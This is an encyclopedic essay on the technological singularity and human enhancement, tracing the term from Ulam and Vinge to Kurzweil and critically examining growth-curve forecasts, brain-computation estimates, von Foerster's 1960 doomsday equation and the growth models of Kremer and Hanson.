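# The technological singularity and gradual human enhancement: what was forecast and how the forecasts were received

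## The meanings of "singularity" and "human enhancement"

The technological singularity is a supposed point beyond which technical change is too rapid or too alien for present humans to predict. Most writers who expect such a point think that minds more intelligent than any human, usually machines, will cause it. Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's capacities above their normal level, through drugs, surgery, implants or changes to genes. The two subjects share much of their literature because enhancement is one possible way to produce minds beyond the present human range. Both terms are imprecise. Authors use "singularity" for at least three different claims, some of which contradict one another, and nobody has clearly distinguished enhancing a person from treating one.

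### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is no longer well-behaved. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down there.

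The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was the first writer known to apply the word "singularity" to human history. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay on a colleague who had died the year before, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The essay has only one sentence on the matter and does not record who said what. In mathematics, an essential singularity is more irregular than the singularity of 1/x at zero, because near it a function comes arbitrarily close to every value and so has no limit, finite or infinite. Both men knew this technical sense, but the sentence gives no evidence that either of them meant it.

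Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the word "singularity" its present use. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The entry's earliest printed example is a short piece by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding, as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge also complained, as a science-fiction writer, that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible, and that a novelist who wanted to set one more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

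Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, separated this idea from Ulam's. Von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Vinge also distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which thinks as people do but faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which is better in kind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. The claim that nobody can see past the singularity relies on the strong kind, because a fast human mind would still reason in ways that other humans recognise.

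The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a much larger public. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined it as a future period in which technical change is fast and deep enough to transform human life irreversibly. He based the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary and technical progress speeds up exponentially across successive technologies. He also compares the singularity to a black hole, but for its pull. A black hole alters matter more and more as it falls towards the edge, and he argues that the coming singularity is already altering institutions in the same way. In his account, growth rates always stay finite. Kurzweil also prints Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, although Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating",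 which fits other curves as well.

### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) was tired of hearing the different meanings of "singularity" treated as one idea, so he divided the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change, which holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

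Vinge's school is called the event horizon, meaning a limit on what can be predicted. Its core claim is that minds above the human level will make the future different in kind from anything that new gadgets could bring. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argues that anyone who could predict its moves could play at its level.

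One meaning of "singularity" is an intelligence explosion, the idea held by Yudkowsky and by the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, they form a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and it reaches superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task) before it meets physical limits. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical treatment of the argument, takes this to be what people now often mean by "singularity".

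The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. A forecast of 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the horizon claim that such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the explosion claim, since progress should leave the old curve once the researchers are machines. The horizon and explosion claims conflict more mildly, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Predicting that superintelligence will arise quickly means predicting something beyond the horizon, but only how capable the new minds will be, not what they will do.

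Kurzweil's answer to the second conflict is that if acceleration must at some point outrun human thought, machine intelligence will take over the work and continue the trend. He therefore expects the curve to stay smooth when machines improve their own design, while Yudkowsky expects it to break. Definitions won't settle this disagreement, which is about how strongly the speed of research in fact depends on the speed of the minds that do it.

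The horizon claim, in its absolute form, is the weakest of the three. Spectators could safely predict that Deep Blue would beat them, even though they could not predict its moves. Kurzweil finds it difficult, though not impossible, to look past the horizon. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the question on the Extropians mailing list, a forum of early transhumanists (people who hold that humans may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits). Hal Finney took up the familiar comparison that posthumans would be to people as people are to insects. He pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing about humans but avoids them along with other large animals, and that this model works reasonably well for its purposes.

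Vinge's wording changed over the years. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". By the 1998 debate, he was claiming that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". The later claim leaves room for forecasts, which removes most of the conflict with extrapolation but also much of what made the idea distinctive. The economist Robin Hanson had tried to hold Finney and colleagues to Vinge's concept, but gave up when he decided that it meant little more than big changes arriving with superhuman minds.

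*Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) gives a longer list of meanings. It distinguishes technology that speeds up its own development from intelligence that does so, and both from the emergence of superintelligence. An old Extropian FAQ defined the singularity as the moment when progress is fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky dismissed that definition because it came with no argument for why the moment mattered, though S-shaped growth curves do have such a point.

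### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Under exponential growth, a quantity grows in proportion to its size, so its doubling time is constant. Under hyperbolic growth, its growth is more than proportional to its size, for instance proportional to the square of its size. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. A logistic curve, or S-curve, begins much like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10.

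| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.54 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20 | 2.92 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3 |
| 40 | 16 | no value | 3.86 |

With t for the year, the formulas are 2^(t/10), 20/(20 − t) and 4/(1 + 3^(1 − t/10)). For the first ten years the three columns differ by less than 10 percent, so an observer with rough measurements could not tell which curve the data followed. After that, the hyperbolic curve doubles in 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, with every doubling falling before year 20. The logistic curve is steepest at year 10, which is where the Extropian FAQ would have put the singularity.

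Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with a graph of 1/x, which is a hyperbola. But he forecasts exponential growth, or "double" exponential growth in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Of these three curves, only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense, because the other two are finite at every date. Kurzweil also writes of a "knee" at which an exponential trend turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point. Plotting the same curve over a longer period moves the apparent knee to a later date.

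### Enhancement, therapy and intelligence amplification

Therapy restores or protects health, while enhancement raises a capacity above normal. Setting a broken leg is therapy, whereas a drug that let a healthy runner go twice as far would be enhancement. The distinction is hard to apply because "normal" can mean what is typical of the species, what is typical at a given age, or what the person could do before.

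Vaccinating a healthy person counts as enhancement if enhancement means increasing someone's capacities, because it cures nothing and lets them resist an infection that would make an unvaccinated person ill. Doctors count vaccines as medicine because their purpose is to prevent disease. But a definition of therapy that includes preventing disease would probably also include a drug that slowed ageing, since ageing raises the risk of most fatal diseases.

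Spectacles for a short-sighted child are a clear case of therapy. Reading glasses at sixty are a less clear case, because nearly everyone of that age has lost some near focus. The glasses restore the wearer's earlier sight, but they also make it better than is normal at sixty. Binoculars use similar lenses to give a range that no human eye has ever had.

A smartphone lets a healthy owner store facts, calculate and navigate better than any unaided person. Judged by capacity alone, that is a large enhancement, but many people would not call it one because the phone stays outside the body and its owner can put it down. Far fewer would object to the word if a surgeon implanted a device with the same functions, even though the owner could do nothing new. Ordinary usage seems to depend on where the device is as well as on what it does.

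Intelligence amplification means using technology, inside or outside the body, to make people think better, as opposed to building a separate artificial mind. Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. His example in the 1993 paper was a person with a PhD who, using a good computer workstation, could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test then in existence. Enhancement and amplification partly overlap. A memory implant in a healthy person would be both, but a drug for stronger muscles is only enhancement, and a search engine is only amplification because it doesn't alter anyone's body.

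### An abrupt change or a gradual one

These terms describe two possible futures. In one, machines surpass human intelligence, improve themselves, and soon create a world in which unenhanced people play no active part. In the other, people continue to extend their abilities with tools, medicine and implants, as they have long done, and no date separates the human era from what follows.

The authors do not divide neatly between the singularity and human enhancement. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The last three all involve people. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development work has already been done in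 humans, and recommended projects as modest as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Vinge had also hoped that this route would be clearly safer, but in the end was sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options.

Human enhancement does not have to be slow either. In the debate among Finney and colleagues, Vinge distinguished a sudden, or "hard", takeoff from a soft one, and guessed that amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive. Yudkowsky illustrates the intelligence explosion with people who have brain-computer interfaces and use their augmented minds to design the next generation of interfaces. Who changes is therefore a separate question from how fast they change, and it is a hypothesis in need of evidence that machines would bring abrupt change and people gradual change.

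Kurzweil expects humans to merge gradually with machines. In his view, neural implants have already begun the merger, and the nonbiological part of human intelligence will grow until it predominates. He holds that the result will still be human, because humans are the species that seeks to reach beyond its limits. People who kept enhancing themselves would experience the change as gradual, but Kurzweil concedes that it would look like a rupture in history to those who did not.

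A gradual singularity is also hard to date, and may already have happened. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the debate of Finney and colleagues, remarked that reputedly no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and that companies already produce things too complex for any one mind to grasp. On that view, language, money, writing and law had already brought about a singularity, or people were living in the middle of one. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference thought the singularity had happened centuries ago. An abrupt singularity can be dated by a specific event, the creation of a mind more capable than any human's, but its defenders have to show that a runaway would follow.

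## Extrapolating from accelerating progress

Kurzweil dates the singularity by extending curves of past progress into the future. His argument, as Kurzweil gave it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and later in *The Singularity Is Near*, has four premises:

1. The computing power that a fixed sum of money buys grows exponentially, and the growth rate itself is rising.
2. When one computing technology nears its limits, another takes over, so the growth continues.
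3. Technology in general follows the same pattern, as did biological evolution before it, so the trend is not an accident of one industry.
4. Enough computing power, with software that scientists can learn from the brain, produces human-level intelligence and then goes beyond it.

From these four premises he concludes that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything that any human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes both dates. The premise about prices has by far the best measurements behind it.

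### What $1,000 of computing buys

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil instead plots the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, after correcting for inflation, which lets him include machines that had no transistors. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already extended the curve in this way, back to the mechanical calculators of the early twentieth century. Kurzweil's version plots 49 machines. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth gives a straight line, his points bend upwards.

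He explains the bend with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use computers to design computers. Together these give dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = k·e^(nt)·W. The solution is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay is a slower curve, whose exponent grows with the square of time, but the formula he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

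The extrapolation depends heavily on the assumption that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which knowledge is added. If engineers had already made the easy discoveries, doubling computing power might add knowledge only 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). At constant spending, computing power would then grow with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential.

Kurzweil's fitted formula for C, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

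log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

"The Law of Accelerating Returns", Ray Kurzweil's 2001 essay, fits a formula to the computing speed that $1,000 buys. The formula gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. The time this speed takes to double falls from about four years in 1900 to 14.5 months in 2000 and 10.5 months in 2026.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,100 in 2001 dollars, allows a rough check of Kurzweil's formula. By the company's specifications, the card performs about 10^14 standard 32-bit operations a second, or about 3 × 10^15 of the cruder 4-bit operations that some AI programs can use. The formula gives 5 × 10^16 for that date. The card is therefore roughly four to eight years behind the curve, depending on which operations are counted, even before adding the price of the rest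 of the computer. Measured from the formula's level in 2000, computing power per dollar doubled every 15 to 20 months. That is still very fast exponential growth, but it shows no sign of the shrinking doubling time that the formula requires.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter. This total had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Kurzweil's formula implies 2.2-fold growth for 2026, but the similarity is weak evidence for the formula, because total computing power also rises when buyers spend more. If spending doubled in a year, a 2.5-fold rise would require only 25 percent more computing per dollar.

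In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Both series are more relevant to the spending term in Kurzweil's model than to his price curve. They confirm that people are investing heavily in computing, as he expected.

### Whether a new technology always takes over

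Kurzweil regards Moore's law as the fifth stage in a series of computing technologies that ran from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. In his view, each technology follows an S-curve, and together the curves form a continuing exponential. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. That replacement has not yet happened, and AI companies still run their models on silicon integrated circuits.

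Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, thinks the whole sequence will level off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that every exponential in nature is the early part of a logistic curve, and that a series of small S-curves usually fits inside a larger one. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left to find.

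Kurzweil accepts that a ceiling exists. He puts it at the physical limits of what matter and energy can compute, and calculates that computing will not approach them in this century. So he and Modis disagree about how high the ceiling is, and the early part of a curve provides very little evidence about that. Modis concedes this in another context, where he fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and found that the ceiling was uncertain by as much as 75 percent either way.

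His estimate of the ceiling is much lower than Kurzweil's. He takes the "knee" of an exponential to be the point where a growing technology starts to affect society seriously. In his examples this happens at 7 to 13 percent of the final level, which leaves room for a further 7- to 14-fold increase. For Moore's law he allows a factor of 8 at most. Intel's Poulson processor, the newest chip in his chart, had about 3 billion transistors, and by 2022 Nvidia was selling a chip with 80 billion. That is a different type of chip, but a 26-fold increase is hard to reconcile with his limit. The method was doubtful anyway, since there is no obvious reason why a technology's physical limit should be tied to the level at which people begin to notice it.

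Still, Modis has a point about the series of technologies. Four successful transitions from one technology to the next are a short record and do not guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil needs an engineering argument that something better than the flat silicon chip is feasible and affordable, and he offers candidates. But this is ordinary technological forecasting, with the usual uncertainty, and calling it a law does not strengthen it.

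### Evolution and history on one chart

The broadest form of the law covers everything from the first cells to the World Wide Web. Each major step in early life took billions of years, *Homo sapiens* emerged in hundreds of thousands of years, and by 2001, in Kurzweil's view, a "paradigm shift", or fundamental change of approach, took only a few years. He estimated that the rate of these shifts was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000. A constant ten-year doubling gives about 14,800 years, and his figure is higher because he assumes faster acceleration. Progress in general has no unit of measurement, so Kurzweil counts important events.

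Kurzweil's best-known chart plots, on logarithmic axes, how long ago each event happened against the time that passed before the next one. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present. Kevin Drum (2005), a *Washington Monthly* writer who accepted most of Kurzweil's case, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that inventions on the scale of agriculture or the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

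Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend such a line, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present never reaches the future. The chart shows only that change has accelerated, and a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. He is right, but this means his most famous chart doesn't support any particular date.

Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay of 2006 on his site The Technium, made a more general complaint. The chart always points to "now". If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have put the singularity in 1800. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but the point doesn't depend on him.)

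This is only partly true, because Kelly's argument depends on how people choose the events. Events 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 1,250, 625 and 312 years before 2000 would form a straight line pointing at 2000 on Kurzweil's chart, because each gap is half the time that was left. A person in 1800 who plotted the same list would have found the later gaps too long, and the line would have levelled off. To make the line point at 1800, that person would have needed to list more events from the recent past. They would quite likely have done so, since a list from 1800 might well have included the lightning rod and the hot-air balloon, which few people would now set beside agriculture.

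The biologist P. Z. Myers argued that Kurzweil had picked many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kurzweil had already included a chart in the 2005 book that combines fifteen lists of key events from outside sources and shows the same trend. The chart removes the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory, but all fifteen lists could still share a bias, because anyone who compiles such a list knows far more about the last few centuries than about the Stone Age.

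Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, recounts that the charts in Kurzweil's book used data behind 28 milestones that Modis had compiled from thirteen sources. Modis assumes that all the milestones were equally important, and that importance is the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a shorter gap therefore added more complexity. An exponential and a logistic curve fitted the past about equally well, except at the latest point, but they gave very different forecasts. The exponential put new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis had seen no new milestones by the time he wrote and took this as evidence for the logistic.

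Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. The exponential forecast required far more than one milestone by 2023, but this one came ten years earlier than the logistic forecast predicted. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, expects the next milestone around 2050 and still believes that complexity is near its peak.

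The evidence for a peak is weak. In Modis's latest list, the most recent gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so they have not begun to lengthen. He notes that everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential and hardly affects the fitted curve. That leaves about five gaps to determine a curve with three adjustable constants. With so few gaps, a good fit is easy to get, and judging one or two events differently could change the forecast.

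Jonathan Huebner, another physicist, tried to measure innovation per person. In a 2005 paper he divided counts of important innovations by world population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. American patents per head peaked around 1915. Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary. Myers later raised much the same objection against Kurzweil. Even if Huebner's counts are sound, they do not contradict an acceleration in the total. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovation per head could have fallen by three-quarters while the world produced as many innovations as before. Huebner's figures do suggest that each innovation now takes more people, which counts against Kurzweil's assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to the effort put into it.

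### How much computing a brain needs

To predict from the price curve when hardware will reach human level, Kurzweil estimates how many calculations the brain performs per second. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and gets 2 × 10^16.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which he said detects edges and motion in about ten images of a million points each per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14. Kurzweil's figure is 200 times higher, though his calculations and Moravec's instructions are not quite the same unit. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*,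 a reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 from four methods and said that he used the top of it to be cautious.

Both figures could still be far too low. If each neuron had 10,000 connections, and simulating each signal took 100 calculations instead of one, simulating a brain would take 1,000 times as much computing power as Kurzweil assumes. The table gives the year in which $1,000 would buy enough computing power to simulate one brain, starting from the formula's value for 2000.

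| Growth after 2000 | Brain needs 2 × 10^13 | Brain needs 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | Brain needs 2 × 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2014 | 2024 | 2032 |
| Doubling every 14.5 months | 2016 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Doubling every two years | 2026 | 2046 | 2066 |

Kurzweil says that even errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate move the dates by relatively few years. This is true on his own curve, where a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, which take eight and a half years at the pace his formula gives for the 2020s. With a doubling time of two years, they take twenty. The dates are therefore more sensitive to the growth rate than to the brain estimate, and the growth rate implied by the RTX 5090 is lower than the formula's. Kurzweil's projections after 2000 also assume a type of calculation that is suited to simulating neurons and at least 100 times cheaper than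 the ordinary kind, which he estimates brings the dates forward by about six years.

### From hardware to intelligence

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software to think. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines, and expected cheap hardware of human capacity in the 2020s. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected scientists to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, with scanners outside the skull and eventually nanorobots inside it. In 2006 he thought they would understand how the brain's several hundred regions work within about twenty years, a few years before his date of 2029.

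Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this step in a 2011 article in *Technology Review*. AI Impacts summarises their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Developers who want human-level software must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create an equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively. Allen and Greaves expected it to slow, because of what they called the complexity brake. They argue, in a passage Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain is an extreme case, because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer consists of billions of identical transistors.

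In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not appear to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written specifically to answer such objections. His main argument against the complexity brake, which had also appeared in the reply to Kelly, was that the genome contains the brain's design and, without its repetitions, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information. He concluded that the design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, because growth repeats the same patterns.

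That is a good answer to the claim that every structure in the brain needs its own explanation, but a weaker one to the complexity brake itself, which is about how long understanding takes. A short set of instructions can be very hard to decipher, particularly when it works through a growing embryo and years of experience. Fourier transforms and prime numbers have short definitions too, and mathematicians have studied the primes for more than two thousand years.

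AI developers mostly made progress without a detailed theory of the brain. They trained large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of data and found that the networks improved as computing power grew. Programs built this way now converse, write software and prove theorems. Allen and Greaves may well have been right that neuroscience would be slow, but neuroscience did not hold AI back as they expected. Kurzweil was wrong to expect so much from reverse-engineering the brain, and Moravec's simpler observation about faster machines has held up better than either argument.

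The date of 2045 also depends on an assumption about how much computing capacity a singularity requires. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil supposes that by then $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for ten billion human brains, and that the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. If a brain needs 1,000 times more computation than he estimates, the same machines would still have a million times that capacity. It is hard to see why a singularity would require a billion times the capacity of all human brains rather than a million or a thousand times.

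The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the underlying objection in 2006, that an exponential curve has no knee. Kurzweil conceded to Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but answered that its effects differ. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew eightfold again, from 10 million to 80 million, with far greater consequences. The example is fair, but it relies on facts about society rather than the shape of the curve. People learned how many connected computers it takes to change a society by watching it happen, and could not have worked out the number beforehand from the price of computing.

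## Growth curves that reach infinity at a date

Kurzweil's curves are finite at every date, so he has to judge how much computing amounts to a singularity. A fitted hyperbola requires no such judgement, because its formula gives the date when the curve reaches infinity. In the best-known example, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* in November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their curve reached infinity on the date in the title.

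### The doomsday equation

Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food, and the usual result is an S-curve. Von Foerster and his students supposed that humans might be an exception, since they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might protect itself better from hunger and disease, and so grow faster. They wrote this as an equation in which the growth rate rises with a power of the population N:

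dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

For any positive k, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. The 24 estimates gave k = 0.99 and a date of 2026.87, so the population in year t is

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because k is almost 1, the growth rate is nearly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time left. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling was due in about 33 years. The formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 percent. It is much less accurate further back. By the paper's own calculation, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

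The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so choosing a particular Friday was showmanship. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern adds in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and that in an earlier version humanity would "choke" to death instead of being squeezed. Von Foerster always kept up the performance in print, and even wrote a withering reply to one letter before the editors told him that its author was joking.

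The paper argued that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and called for preventing this by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), and the later ones are United Nations estimates. For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby, a defender of the equation, titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in the bibliography of his *Papers on World Population*). The population fell behind the curve in about 1993.

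But the growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. The formula requires average growth of 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s, 2.4 percent in the 1980s and 3.1 percent in the 1990s. By Kremer's figures, actual growth was 2.0 percent in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak at about 2.3 percent in 1963, three years after the paper. The total population was a poor guide to whether the model still worked, because rapid growth in the 1960s had pushed it above the formula's predictions, and it stayed above them for another thirty years.

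Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026) attributes the fall to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. Easier access to contraception also helped. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is roughly the cut that von Foerster and his students had asked for. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but von Foerster's paper did end by recommending smaller families.

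By the time the date arrived, public worry had mostly shifted from too many people to too few. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, noted that the world had about 8.3 billion people and that demographers in dozens of countries were concerned about too few births. Pielke gave the forecast credit for its first thirty years. But the curve could not have held until that date, because pregnancy takes nine months, so a population's doubling time cannot shrink to zero.

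### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his students had suggested that cooperation makes population growth accelerate, but had not said how. Kremer proposed a mechanism in which more people produce more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people.

In the first half, each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention takes the same resources to create however many people use it. The growth rate of the level of technology, A, is therefore proportional to the population, p. It equals g × p, where g is the research productivity of one person.

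The second half is Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per head falls to subsistence. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the last. Income per head is then A × p^(α − 1). If it always returns to subsistence, the population p must be proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). With α at two-thirds, doubling the level of technology, A, lets the land support eight times as many people.

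Combining the two halves gives

growth rate of p = g/(1 − α) × p

which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

Kremer's second test did not depend on total world population. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. As his model predicts, the largest, in Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology by 1500, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. But there are only a handful of cases, and the larger landmasses also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, so population size may not fully explain the differences in technology.

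Kremer's fuller model can also account for the slowdown. In it, population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes gradually rise above subsistence. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth eventually falls. The acceleration thus causes its own end, and there is no reason to expect it to resume unless something else replaces the extra people as a source of new technology.

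### One curve or several jumps

Kremer's population table fits a smooth acceleration less well than his summary suggests. Population grew by 0.12 percent a year in the last thousand years BC. In the next thousand years it grew by only 0.04 percent a year, although there were more people to have ideas. Between 1000 and 1700 the growth rate was back to 0.12 percent. The Black Death and the Mongol invasions explain some of the slow growth, but on a hyperbola the growth rate would have risen throughout. Most of the acceleration in the table comes in two episodes, after the start of farming and after 1700.

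Robin Hanson (2000) built a theory on that pattern. Hanson fitted world output over two million years with three exponential "growth modes", which he called hunting, farming and industry. Within a mode the doubling time is constant, and acceleration happens only when a new mode takes over. Hanson gave round figures in a 2008 essay for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
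|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

If another mode arrived with a speed-up in the same range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought machines able to replace human minds were the most plausible cause. He observed that each mode had multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one began. Growth of that size takes about 125 years at 15 years per doubling, and world output has already grown more than a hundredfold since 1820. By this reasoning, a new mode could well begin this century.

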